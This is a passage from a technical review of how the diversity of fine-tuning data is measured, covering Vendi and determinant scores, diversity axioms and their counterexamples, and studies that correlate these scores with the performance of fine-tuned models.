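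$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in S} \phi(x)\,\phi(x)^{\top}$$

has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $K/n$, and computing the score from it takes time proportional to $d^2 n$. For 10,000 examples with 768-dimensional embeddings, that is about 170 times less work than $n^3$.

The smaller matrix has only $d$ eigenvalues, so with cosine similarity the score cannot exceed $d$, however many examples the set contains. If the embeddings have 1,000 dimensions, a set with ten copies each of 1,000 examples with mutually perpendicular embeddings scores 1,000, and no set of 10,000 different examples can score higher. Maximising this score on a large dataset therefore does not guarantee that the dataset is free of duplicates.

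Gaussian similarity has no such ceiling. It is $\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where $\lVert x-y\rVert$ is the straight-line distance between two embeddings and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. However, the shortcut does not work for Gaussian similarity, and in practice the exact calculation requires too much computation at about 20,000 examples. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) still keeps to that limit for this reason.

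A developer with a larger dataset can score a random sample, but the result may depend on the sample's size. Friedman and Dieng cite a proof that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the sample size, and they show that a sample's entropy is on average no higher than the population's. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, doubt that the proof guarantees much at practical sample sizes. They show that with cosine similarity, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the dimension of the embeddings. For a set of photographs with 768-dimensional embeddings, the cosine score had almost levelled off by 5,000 examples, while the Gaussian score was still rising at 20,000. They saw the same contrast in 400,000 paragraphs about different countries, written by GPT-4. Gaussian Vendi scores are therefore comparable only between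 samples of equal size.

Ospanov and Farnia propose a truncated score that keeps only the $t$ largest eigenvalues and divides the sum of the others equally among those $t$. This score converges once the sample is large enough in proportion to $t$. They also prove that two common approximations to the Vendi score converge to the truncated score, not the original, so a published "Vendi score" for a very large dataset may actually be the truncated score. The score of order 2 avoids both difficulties. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared entries of $K/n$, so it requires no eigenvalues, and it converges for every similarity function.

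### The determinant as a volume

The determinant score, $\det K$, is the product of the eigenvalues of the same similarity matrix, whereas the Vendi score uses their entropy. The determinant score is best known for its use in determinantal point processes, which randomly select subsets with probability proportional to each subset's determinant.

Geometrically, the determinant is the square of an area or volume. If each example is an arrow of length 1, two arrows form the sides of a parallelogram, and three form the edges of a slanted box. For two texts with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$, which is 1 for unrelated texts, 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5, and 0 for duplicates, whose parallelogram is flat. For the four texts above, it is $(1-s^2)^2$, or about 0.56 when $s$ is 0.5. With many examples, the determinant can become too small for a computer to store, so programs usually work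 with the log-determinant, the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues.

A single duplicate makes the determinant 0, however diverse the rest of the set is. A set of 100 mutually unrelated texts has a determinant of 1 and a Vendi score of 100. Adding a copy of one text changes the determinant to 0 and the Vendi score to 99.6. With cosine similarity, the determinant is also 0 for any set that has more examples than the embeddings have dimensions, because the embeddings cannot all be linearly independent. Adding a small positive number to each diagonal entry of $K$ prevents the zero, but the result then depends on the number chosen.

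### Three axioms and their counterexamples

Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Measuring Diversity*, asked what any reasonable diversity score should do. They consider sets of a fixed size and scores that depend only on the distances (or similarities) between the items, and they propose three axioms:

- Monotonicity: if at least one distance grows and none shrinks, the score rises.
- Uniqueness: if a new item, different from all the others, replaces a duplicate, the score rises.
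- Continuity: the score does not jump when distances change by a tiny amount.

None of the 14 existing measures they reviewed satisfies all three. They distinguish two kinds of failure. A measure may rank a particular pair of sets wrongly or, more seriously, give its highest possible score to a set that is not diverse.

Average distance fails in the more serious way. Mironov and Prokhorenkova place 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. The average distance between points is 0.91, the highest possible, when four points are piled up in each corner, but only 0.71 when the points are spread evenly over the square. Moving a point towards the edge takes it further from most of the others, and this outweighs the lost distance to the few points it lands on. When Yang and colleagues selected real data for the greatest total distance, the selection showed the same tendency, drawing mostly on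 a small part of the pool.

The nearest-neighbour distance has the opposite weakness. The score is 0.1 when 15 of the 16 points coincide in a corner and one lies elsewhere, but 0 when the points occupy eight different positions with two at each, because every point then has a copy. Maximising the score does spread points out, so it is safer as a target for selection than as a way to compare existing datasets.

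The Vendi score violates monotonicity. In Mironov and Prokhorenkova's example, three points lie on a circle and their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. The second point is 0.6 radians from the first, and the third is 1.4 radians beyond the second. When the third point moves 0.1 radians further from both of the others, the score falls from 1.941 to 1.916.

This happens because cosine similarity is negative for angles above 90 degrees. The first and third points start about 115 degrees apart, with a similarity of -0.42, and end about 120 degrees apart, with a similarity of -0.50. The Vendi score depends on each embedding only through the product $\phi(x)\phi(x)^{\top}$, which stays the same when $\phi(x)$ reverses direction, so opposite vectors count as identical. Two texts score 2 if their similarity is 0, but only 1 if it is -1, the same as duplicates. On the circle, moving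 the third point brings it closer to the opposite of the first, which lowers the score more than moving away from the second raises it. The problem could matter for G-Vendi, which applies the score to loss gradients, since two examples can push a model's weights in opposite directions.

Pasarkar and Dieng list monotonicity among the axioms of diversity and say that the Vendi scores satisfy the same axioms as the Hill numbers. The counterexample shows that their claim is wrong for order 1. *PLDiv* (2026), which proposes a rival measure, also lists the Vendi score as not generally monotone.

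The problem also occurs when all similarities are positive. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Geometric Kernel Diversity* using Gaussian similarity, which is always positive. They place one point at a distance of 1 from each of two others and increase the distance between those two from 1.76 to 1.99. The Vendi score falls from 2.294 to 2.288, and the determinant falls from 0.375 to 0.347.

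The geometry of the determinant helps to explain such cases. Mironov and Prokhorenkova give an example with three items, in which the third has a similarity of 0.6 to the first and 0.7 to the second. When the similarity between the first two rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the determinant should fall, but it rises from 0.278 to 0.312. The first two arrows form the base of the box, and as they become more alike, the square of its area falls from 0.96 to 0.91. But the third arrow also moves further from the plane of the other two, so the square of the box's height rises from 0.29 to 0.34. This more than offsets the loss in area, so the determinant rises. Similarly, two very different texts can together account for most of a third, and they may account for less of it once they start to repeat each other.

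Both scores also violate uniqueness. The determinant of three identical items is 0, and it stays at 0 when a different item replaces one of them. For the Vendi score, take three points on a circle at 0, 0.2 and 0.5 radians. Moving the middle point onto the first creates a duplicate, but the score rises from 1.188 to 1.234 because the point has moved from the middle of the set to its edge. The Vendi score of order 2 also violates uniqueness, but it satisfies monotonicity if no similarity is negative, since it depends only on the sum of the squared similarities.

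| Score | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | yes | no | yes | $n^2$ |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | no | no | yes | $n^2$ |
| Vendi score | no | no | yes | $n^3$ |
| Vendi score of order 2 | yes, without negative similarities | no | yes | $n^2$ |
| Determinant | no | no | yes | $n^3$ |
| Share of distinct items | no | yes | no | $n$ |

An artificial counterexample can exaggerate a problem, so Ban and colleagues measured how often the scores go wrong around real data. They divided 50,000 photographs into groups of ten from the same category and embedded them. They then increased the distance between each pair of images in a group, one pair at a time, leaving all other distances unchanged. In a separate test, they replaced one image at a time with a copy of another from its group, trying every combination. The table shows how often the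 score moved in the wrong direction. The percentages in its first column are median increases.

| Change | Average distance | Vendi | Vendi, order 2 | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One distance grows by 11% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 39% |
| One distance grows by 39% | 0% | 34% | 0% | 88% |
| A copy replaces an image | 19% | 2% | 13% | 0% |

The Vendi score often made errors on distance when the changes were large, but the errors were tiny. The median fall in the score was 0.045 per cent, and no fall reached 1 per cent. The determinant fell by at least 5 per cent in about 40 per cent of the largest changes. These rates depend on the width $\sigma$ of the Gaussian. Doubling it raised the Vendi score's error rate for the largest changes from 34 to 62 per cent. The groups were also very small, and no comparable figures exist for sets of thousands of texts.

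### Scores that satisfy all three axioms

Mironov and Prokhorenkova proved that their axioms are consistent by constructing two measures that satisfy them. For a set of $n$ items, MultiDimVolume takes each size $k$ from 2 to $n$, finds the $k$ items with the largest product of pairwise distances, and adds up these products. Three points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line score 2 for the best pair and 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 for all three, a total of 4. Points at 0, 0 and 2 score 2 for the best pair and 0 for all three, a total of 2. The average distance is 1.33 for both sets, so it cannot distinguish them. The other measure, IntegralMaxClique, finds the largest group of items that are all at least a distance $t$ apart, adds up the distances within the group, and integrates the result over all values of $t$.

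Both measures are NP-hard to compute. A fast algorithm for either could also find the largest group of people in a social network who all know each other, and nobody knows an algorithm that does this quickly for every network. Mironov and Prokhorenkova suggest that such measures might be usable for about 100 items, but a fine-tuning set of 10,000 is too large. They left open whether any practical measure can satisfy all three axioms.

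Ban and colleagues answered the question for points in ordinary Euclidean space, which includes embeddings. Their measure, Geometric Kernel Diversity, places an identical hill of volume 1 over each point and takes the total volume the hills cover, counting overlaps once. Duplicates have the same hill and distant points have hills that barely overlap, so the result is again an effective number. For points on a line, the score starts at 1, and each gap of length $g$ between neighbours adds $g / \sqrt{g^2 + (2\sigma)^2}$, where $\sigma$ sets the width of the hills. With $\sigma = 1$, the requests at 0, 4 and 12 from the recipe example score 2.86, and those at 1, 3 and 12 score 2.68. Exact calculation is practical in up to three dimensions. In higher dimensions, a randomised method can estimate the score to any chosen accuracy, and for a fixed accuracy its running time is proportional to $nd$.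 The general question, where the distances need not come from points in space, is still open. Ban and colleagues do not argue that their measure is better than the others for any particular application.

### Whether training data need the axioms

A score that satisfies the axioms is not necessarily a better guide to choosing training data. Monotonicity seems the hardest axiom to reject, because a procedure that maximises a score without it may gain by making two examples more alike. But monotonicity conflicts with coverage. Suppose the budget allows only two of the six requests on the line, where the recipes are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the chess problem is at 12. Monotonicity requires {0, 12} to score higher than {2, 12}, because its requests are 12 apart rather than 10. Yet the recipe at 2 represents the other recipes better than the one at 0 does. The distances from each request in the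 pool to the nearest selected one add up to 6 for {2, 12} and 10 for {0, 12}. Mironov and Prokhorenkova use "diversity" and "coverage" interchangeably, but their framework contains no pool, so it cannot distinguish the two. A score also probably should not keep rising with distance once two examples have nothing in common. A model may learn no more from bread and contract law than from bread and cakes plus some third topic, whatever the distances are.

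The uniqueness axiom is sensible when the budget is fixed, since a copy takes the place of something new. It still matters when developers remove exact copies before computing a score. If a continuous score rates a copy above a distinct example, it will also rate a very close paraphrase above that example, and a search for exact copies would miss the paraphrase.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that any score with both uniqueness and continuity must be the same regardless of which items have duplicates. If 10,000 examples contain only two distinct texts, such a score can't change whether each text appears 5,000 times or one appears 9,999 times and the other once. The Vendi score is 2 in the even case and 1.001 in the lopsided one. Mironov and Prokhorenkova find their result intuitive, because duplicates add no new elements. But the difference matters for training, because the text that appears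 9,999 times contributes almost all of the loss and so almost entirely determines the weight updates. A score that satisfies both axioms can't measure balance among duplicates, although balance is one of Stirling's three components of diversity.

Ba and colleagues adopt an axiom with a similar effect, the "twin property", which requires that adding a duplicate leave diversity unchanged. Friedman and Dieng prove a weaker property of the Vendi score, that merging two identical items does not change it if the merged item keeps their combined weight. The weaker property is more useful for data on which a model will train repeatedly, because it preserves information about how often each text appears.

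Continuity matters because embeddings are imprecise, and a slight change in the embedding model should not overturn a ranking. Mironov and Prokhorenkova also need it to exclude measures that add the share of distinct items to the average distance, rescaled between 0 and 1 so that the number of distinct items always takes priority. Such a sum satisfies monotonicity and uniqueness, but it still scores highest when the points sit in four piles in the corners of the square, nudged slightly apart. In large datasets, though, a small discontinuity does little harm. Partition entropy jumps whenever an example moves from one cluster to another, but the jump is negligible if only one example in 10,000 moves.

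All three axioms concern only distances. If an embedding model places strings of random characters far apart, a set of those strings can get a higher diversity score than a set of useful instructions, even when the score satisfies every axiom. Friedman and Dieng give the same warning about the Vendi score and advise using it alongside a measure of quality.

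## Which scores track the performance of fine-tuned models

A score that violates an axiom may still be useful if it predicts which dataset will produce the best model. Two studies have tested this on large numbers of fine-tuning datasets.

### The NovelSum study

Yang and colleagues worked with a pool of 396,000 examples from three public collections: ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM. They built sets of 10,000 examples in four ways:

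- They drew random samples from the whole pool.
- They applied five selection methods to the pool. K-means takes equal numbers from each cluster. K-Center-Greedy repeatedly adds the example that is furthest from anything selected so far. Repr Filter accepts random examples as long as they are not too similar to one already accepted. QDIT adds whichever example most improves facility location. Farthest takes the examples with the greatest total distance from the others.
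- They drew random samples from single collections, including two outside the pool, Alpaca and Dolly.
- They picked between 1 and 5,000 distinct examples and copied them until they had 10,000.

They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each set and tested the models on MT-bench, which uses conversations with several turns, and AlpacaEval, which uses single requests. GPT-4 judged the responses in both. The researchers converted each result to the number of standard deviations above or below the models' average, then added the two. They then repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, with 25 sets and Qwen-2.5-7B.

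The table gives the correlation of each score with this combined performance. "Average" is the mean of the Pearson and Spearman coefficients.

| Score | LLaMA, Pearson | LLaMA, Spearman | LLaMA, average | Qwen, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Partition entropy | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Radius | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Cluster inertia | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
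| Average distance (Euclidean) | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Vendi score, order 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Facility location | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Average distance (cosine) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Log-determinant | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| vocd-D | -0.43 | -0.17 | -0.30 | -0.31 |
| Type-token ratio | -0.38 | -0.16 | -0.27 | -0.30 |

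NovelSum correlates most strongly with performance for both models. The two lexical scores have negative correlations, which is unsurprising because they rate one example copied 10,000 times above a random sample. Yang and colleagues attribute the middling results of the other scores to what each leaves out. Coverage scores underrate the sets from K-Center-Greedy and Farthest, while distance scores underrate those from QDIT and K-means, which draw more heavily on the crowded parts of the pool. The sets from all four methods performed well.

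Some of the Qwen figures look unreliable. Facility location, which the paper reports as a summed similarity, is 357,000 for sets of 5,000 distinct examples, each included twice, but only 354,000 for the 10,000 examples that QDIT chose to maximise it. Twice as many distinct examples, chosen for coverage, should cover the pool at least as well, so the researchers may have computed the two values differently. The Vendi score is also odd, because it is almost twice as high for QDIT's set as for a random sample, while the other distance-based scores are about the same for both or slightly lower for QDIT's. The correlations of 0.08 and 0.60 may therefore be weak evidence of how well these two scores track performance. The log-determinant is minus infinity for every set with duplicates, and a Pearson coefficient can't be calculated from infinite values, so the researchers must have left out those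 sets or substituted other numbers.

### How much the weak datasets contribute

Of the 53 LLaMA sets, 24 consist of duplicates and five come from single collections. Of the 25 Qwen sets, ten consist of duplicates and five come from single collections. A developer would therefore have other reasons to avoid more than half of the datasets for each model. The runs listed in the paper add up to 53 only if they include three from NovelSelect, a method that maximises NovelSum, although the paper says it left those three out of the correlations.

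The sets with duplicates have 10,000 entries but far fewer distinct examples. Training made three passes over each set, so a model trained on 100 copies each of 100 examples processed every example 300 times. Its poor performance shows that 100 distinct examples are worse than 10,000, which is an effect of size as much as of diversity.

The single collections also differ in more than diversity. ChatGPT wrote the responses in ShareGPT, while an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote those in Alpaca. Yang and colleagues assume that the collections are of similar quality, but they used only one sample from each in case this is wrong.

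To show how much these sets matter, the next table gives the average NovelSum and the combined performance for the ten kinds of dataset in the paper's main comparison, which omits Farthest.

| Dataset | NovelSum, LLaMA | Performance, LLaMA | NovelSum, Qwen | Performance, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.693 | 1.32 | 0.440 | 1.06 |
| K-Center-Greedy | 0.687 | 1.31 | 0.505 | 1.45 |
| QDIT | 0.673 | 1.25 | 0.403 | 1.23 |
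| Random, whole pool | 0.675 | 1.20 | 0.408 | 0.87 |
| Repr Filter | 0.671 | 1.05 | 0.495 | 1.35 |
| Random, ShareGPT | 0.628 | 0.83 | 0.392 | 0.07 |
| Random, WizardLM | 0.591 | 0.72 | 0.349 | -0.08 |
| Random, Alpaca | 0.572 | 0.07 | 0.336 | -0.38 |
| Random, Dolly | 0.500 | -0.14 | 0.320 | -0.49 |
| 100 examples, copied | 0.461 | -1.35 | 0.309 | -0.43 |

With LLaMA, the four selection methods and the random sample from the whole pool lie between 1.05 and 1.32, a range one tenth as wide as the gap between the best and worst datasets. In the original units, they run from 6.17 to 6.33 on MT-bench's ten-point scale and from 72.6 to 75.9 per cent on AlpacaEval. The paper averages three runs but doesn't report how much they varied, so some of these differences could be noise.

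The scores can usefully be compared with a crude label, which is 0 for a dataset of duplicates, 1 for one from a single collection and 2 for one from the whole pool. This label uses no information about embeddings and does not distinguish between the selection methods. The Pearson correlations below are calculated from the averages that Yang and colleagues publish, first for all ten kinds of dataset and then for only the five from the whole pool.

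| Predictor | LLaMA, all ten | LLaMA, whole pool | Qwen, all ten | Qwen, whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Vendi score | 0.86 | -0.13 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Average distance | 0.39 | -0.07 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Facility location (summed similarity) | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.03 | -0.83 |
| Crude label | 0.92 | none | 0.90 | none |

The crude label tracks performance nearly as well as NovelSum and better than the other three scores. Most of the headline correlation therefore reflects differences that a developer could see without a diversity score.

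NovelSum does better than its rivals on the harder test. Within the whole pool, its correlation stays at almost 0.8 for both models. The other three scores have correlations close to zero for LLaMA, and only average distance matches NovelSum for Qwen. But each correlation is based on only five selection methods. If they were a random sample of such methods, a correlation of 0.79 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.3 to nearly 1. The ranking of the methods also differs between the two models. Repr Filter was the worst of the five with LLaMA and the second best with Qwen.

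### The settings of NovelSum

Yang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ (the weight on near neighbours) and $\beta$ (the influence of the pool's density) on the LLaMA datasets.

| Setting | Pearson | Spearman | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, β = 0.5 (standard) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| α = 1, β = 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| α = 2, β = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
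| α = 0, β = 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| α = 0, β = 0 (average distance) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Most of the improvement over average distance comes from the weight on near neighbours, which on its own raises the average correlation from 0.76 to 0.91. Adding the density factor raises it by another 0.06 at $\beta = 0.5$, but lowers it to 0.76 at $\beta = 1$. Without the weight on near neighbours, the density factor makes the score worse than plain average distance. Increasing the number of neighbours in the density calculation from 10 to 20 makes no difference.

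This sensitivity matters because the researchers tested the settings on the same datasets that produced the headline result of 0.97. If they chose the standard values because those gave the highest correlation, that figure partly reflects how well they fitted the score to these datasets. The Qwen result of 0.90 is a better guide because it uses another model and other embeddings, although the datasets came from the same collections and much the same methods.

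Yang and colleagues also tested NovelSum on a simulated pool of 150 points in a plane, from which they made three selections of 20. One was redundant, one was widely spread, and one balanced spread against density. NovelSum ranked them in that order, from lowest to highest. But the researchers had decided beforehand that this was the right order, using the same principles they had used to design the score. The simulation therefore confirms that the formula does what they intended, but provides no evidence about whether models benefit.

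### Topics, tags and tokens

Li and colleagues avoided two of these problems. They collected 117,000 distinct instructions from Alpaca, ShareGPT, Dolly and the small, hand-picked LIMA dataset, so no dataset consists of copies. They then replaced the original responses with new ones generated by a single model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, so response quality should vary much less between datasets.

They varied diversity in three ways, each applied once to the instructions and once to the responses:

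- For topics, they grouped the texts into about 2,000 clusters and changed the number of clusters from which they sampled.
- For tags, they had a language model label each text, merged the labels into about 5,000 groups, and changed the number of different tags in the dataset.
- For tokens, they changed the number of different mid-frequency tokens.

Controlling tokens is harder than controlling topics, because one example can contain more than 20 of the relevant tokens. The method first removes examples from the pool, starting with those that have the most tokens found in no other example, until the desired number of different tokens remains. It then samples from the remaining examples, favouring those whose tokens are missing or rare in the dataset so far.

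For each method, the least diverse dataset it could produce counts as 0 per cent and the most diverse as 100 per cent. The researchers typically built seven datasets across this range, at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on them. A language model then compared each fine-tuned model's responses with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples. A score of 50 means the two were equally good. The table gives the slope of the fitted line as the change in score from 0 to 100 per cent diversity.

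| Examples | Instructions: topics | Instructions: tags | Instructions: tokens | Responses: topics | Responses: tags | Responses: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.37 | 4.93 | -5.45 | 0.73 | 3.61 | 5.35 |
| 20,000 | 1.67 | 3.75 | -2.83 | 0.97 | 1.71 | 6.68 |
| 30,000 | 1.45 | 2.07 | -1.80 | 0.59 | 2.00 | 10.06 |

More varied topics and tags were associated with better models in every case, though the gains from topics were small. In sets of 10,000 examples, a wider range of tokens in the responses was associated with a gain of 5.35 points, but a wider range in the instructions was associated with a loss of 5.45. These effects could cancel out in a diversity score calculated over whole examples.

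Li and colleagues argue that varied response tokens help because they give the model more varied targets and make overfitting less likely. They suggest that varied instruction tokens do harm because a model needs to see recurring patterns in instructions to learn how to follow them. Neither explanation has been tested separately. Alternatively, instructions with many unusual tokens may be poorer training material because they contain more pasted text, code or names.

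Each slope is based on the difference between a method's most diverse dataset and a deliberately narrow one. A random sample's diversity falls somewhere between the two, so a developer who would otherwise sample at random would gain less than the slope indicates.

Nemotron both wrote the training responses and judged the trained models, so it may have rated models higher for imitating it closely. But in 500 comparisons it reversed GPT-4 Turbo's verdict only 8 per cent of the time, and Li and colleagues found the same trend for response tokens when GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B were the judges. Results also improved with response-token diversity on MMLU and LiveBench, which do not use a language model as a judge. The pattern also held for Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-8B.

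### Length and other rival explanations

Li and colleagues also computed several ordinary scores for all their datasets of 10,000 examples and correlated them with performance.

| Measure | Instructions | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | -0.21 | 0.73 |
| Token entropy | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.11 | -0.44 |
| Share of distinct words | -0.36 | -0.47 |
| Share of distinct two-word sequences | -0.14 | -0.41 |
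| Compression ratio | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | -0.02 |

The best predictor of performance is response length, which is not a measure of diversity and is a likely confounder. Longer responses contain more distinct tokens, so creating low-diversity datasets by removing examples with many unique tokens tends to leave short responses. The judge may then simply prefer models that have learned to give longer answers.

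To check this, the researchers built a new series of datasets in which responses averaged about 500 tokens at every level of token diversity. Performance still rose with diversity, much as before, so length cannot explain the whole effect of response-token diversity. Li and colleagues also suggest that length may be incidental, but the rerun does not support this because it held length constant. Showing that length has no effect of its own would require varying length while holding diversity constant.

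A second rerun is harder to reconcile with their account. If varied responses help because they prevent overfitting, varied words ought to help too, but performance no longer rose clearly with diversity when they counted words instead of the model's tokens. They conclude that diversity has to be measured in the same units the model was trained on. Yet choosing data with Llama 2's tokeniser still helped Llama-3-8B, which has a considerably different tokeniser, though the benefit was less reliable.

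Two of the supporting statistics are also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues take the correlation of 0.42 for Self-BLEU as evidence that varied instructions help, but a high Self-BLEU means that texts resemble one another, so the correlation suggests the opposite unless they reversed the sign first. In the longer version of the paper, they report that performance falls as the Gini index of the token distribution rises, and infer that an even distribution is better. But the formula they print for the index, one minus the sum of the squared shares, gives higher values for more even distributions, so either the formula or the inference must be wrong.

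The two studies differ most clearly on average distance. Its correlation with performance was 0.76 for LLaMA in the NovelSum study, where many datasets consisted of duplicates. In the present study, where none did, it was 0.11 for instructions and -0.44 for responses. The studies also used different models and embeddings, so duplicates may not be the only reason for the difference, but a developer can't assume that a correlation found on one collection of datasets will hold on another.

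### Evidence from other kinds of training

Three papers from 2026 test whether diversity scores track performance outside ordinary instruction tuning. In *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) studied classifiers of news topics and sentiment in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. A language model generated a pool of examples, from which five selection methods each picked 64. The researchers added 64 genuine examples to each selection and trained a small multilingual classifier on each combined set. To measure diversity, they took one minus each selected example's highest cosine similarity to any genuine or previously selected example, then averaged the results. They measured performance with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for missed cases and false alarms in each category, then averages across categories.

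| Selection | Diversity | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest quality rating (AlpaGasus-style) | 0.590 | 0.202 |
| First 64 generated | 0.593 | 0.167 |
| Filter, then rank on several criteria (CoSDA-V2) | about 0.60 | 0.163 |
| Filter, then choose at random (CoSDA-EQ) | 0.604 | 0.133 |
| Quality, complexity and diversity (DEITA-style) | 0.649 | 0.128 |

The AlpaGasus-style selection was the least diverse and did best, while the most diverse selection did worst. Ha Xuan and colleagues rightly conclude that variety can't explain the AlpaGasus-style selection's lead, but the experiment is too small to show that diversity does harm. It used one random seed, and in three of the eight combinations of task and language the classifiers nearly all collapsed to the same result. The 95 per cent interval for the winner's advantage over the first 64 examples runs from -0.020 to 0.093. The DEITA-style selection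 also gave weight to complexity, which may have hurt such a small classifier more than diversity did.

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, studied training data for safety classifiers, which detect toxic, sycophantic, hallucinated or unfaithful responses. Real examples of such responses are scarce, so the researchers generated them with activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to push its output towards a chosen concept. They combined four ways of computing the vector with seven steering strengths to produce 28 datasets for each concept. They measured each classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen bad response higher than a randomly chosen good one.

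The starting point for predicting the AUROC was the harmonic mean of how well the synthetic text expressed the concept and how coherent it was. One of three diversity measures was then added.

| Predictor | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Unfaithfulness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and coherence | 0.29 | 0.38 | -0.05 | 0.08 |
| With vocabulary diversity within texts | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
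| With inverse compression ratio | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| With n-gram diversity | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Coherence alone | 0.81 | -0.69 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Adding diversity helped modestly. Only n-gram diversity raised the correlation for all four concepts, and no combination exceeded 0.49. With 28 datasets, a correlation of 0.49 is compatible with a true value between about 0.14 and 0.73. Coherence alone predicted performance much better for three concepts, but its correlation had the wrong sign for sycophancy. Deshpande and colleagues prefer the combination because its sign is consistent. In another test, on unfaithfulness, with the vector added at only one layer, the combinations reached correlations of 0.62 to 0.65.

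Stronger steering usually reduced both coherence and the diversity of the dataset as a whole. A high diversity score may therefore partly reflect gentle steering, which also leaves the text more natural in many other ways. The paper does not report how well diversity alone predicts performance.

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the Vendi score in a study of a model trained on answers to 7,112 questions before reinforcement learning. The answers followed up to 64 problem-solving strategies, such as reasoning by analogy. Each increase in the number of strategies raised the Vendi score. Final performance did not consistently rise with the score, although the best models tended to have high Vendi scores.

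### Using a correlation to choose data

How strongly a score correlates with performance depends on which datasets are compared. Adding more datasets of duplicates to the NovelSum study could raise the coefficients of most scores without making any of them more useful for choosing between two sensible datasets. The figures reported for G-Vendi, which uses gradients instead of embeddings, also depend on the mix of datasets.

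A high correlation between a diversity score and performance across very different datasets is enough to justify rejecting a dataset whose score is far below the others. Several scores that take little compute would be adequate for this. Partition entropy, for example, falls from 9.80 bits for a random sample to 6.50 for 100 copied examples. Choosing between selection methods requires a correlation among datasets with the same number of distinct examples, the same sources and similar response lengths. No score has been shown to have such a correlation across more than a handful of selection methods.

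Maximising a score is an even more demanding use of it, because it produces datasets unlike those used to measure the correlation. The sets that NovelSelect built have a NovelSum of 0.762, well above the previous maximum of 0.693. Models trained on them performed better than those trained on random samples, at 1.55 against 1.20, but the correlation did not guarantee this. Maximising total distance, for example, selected data from only a small part of the pool. To establish whether a high score leads to a better model, researchers have to select data for the score, train a model on it and compare that model with one trained on a random sample of the same size.

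## Measuring diversity in the model's gradients

Scores based on embeddings compare what texts are about, but two texts on different subjects can teach a model much the same thing. For example, a problem about trading cards and one about lemons may need identical arithmetic. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) proposed comparing examples by their loss gradients instead, since the gradient determines how training on an example changes the model. Their score, G-Vendi, is the Vendi score of these gradients. They tested it on about 300 training sets and then used gradients to generate new data.

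### The argument for gradients

Suppose a model with weights $\theta$ takes one training step on an example $z$. The step subtracts the gradient of the loss on $z$, multiplied by a small learning rate $\eta$, and gives new weights $\theta'$. The loss on a second example $z'$ then falls by about

$$l(z';\theta) - l(z';\theta') \approx \eta \, \nabla l(z;\theta) \cdot \nabla l(z';\theta)$$

This first-order approximation, which Jung and colleagues take from Pruthi and colleagues (2020), treats the loss as linear around the current weights. If the two gradients point the same way, training on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$. If they are perpendicular, it has no effect, and if they point in opposite directions, it raises the loss. Say a bread recipe has the gradient (1, 0), a cake recipe (0.8, 0.6) and a proof (0, 1), and $\eta$ is 0.1. A step on the bread recipe lowers the loss on the cake recipe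 by about 0.08 and leaves the loss on the proof unchanged.

A developer who knows the target can look for training examples whose gradients match it. Jung and colleagues consider the case where the target is unknown. They assume that every possible target is equally likely (a uniform prior) and hypothesise that varied gradients will help because they cover more of the possible targets.

The hypothesis is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the approximation. Suppose the budget allows two examples and the test is equally likely to be about bread or proofs. Two bread recipes lower the loss on bread by 0.2 and leave the loss on proofs unchanged, an average reduction of 0.1. One recipe and one proof lower each loss by 0.1, which gives the same average. The varied pair is better only if returns diminish. If the second recipe lowers the loss on bread by only 0.05, because the model has already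 learned most of its content from the first, the average reduction for two recipes falls to 0.075. The first-order approximation omits this effect. It explains why examples with similar gradients teach similar things, but the case for variety depends on the approximation becoming inaccurate as training goes on.

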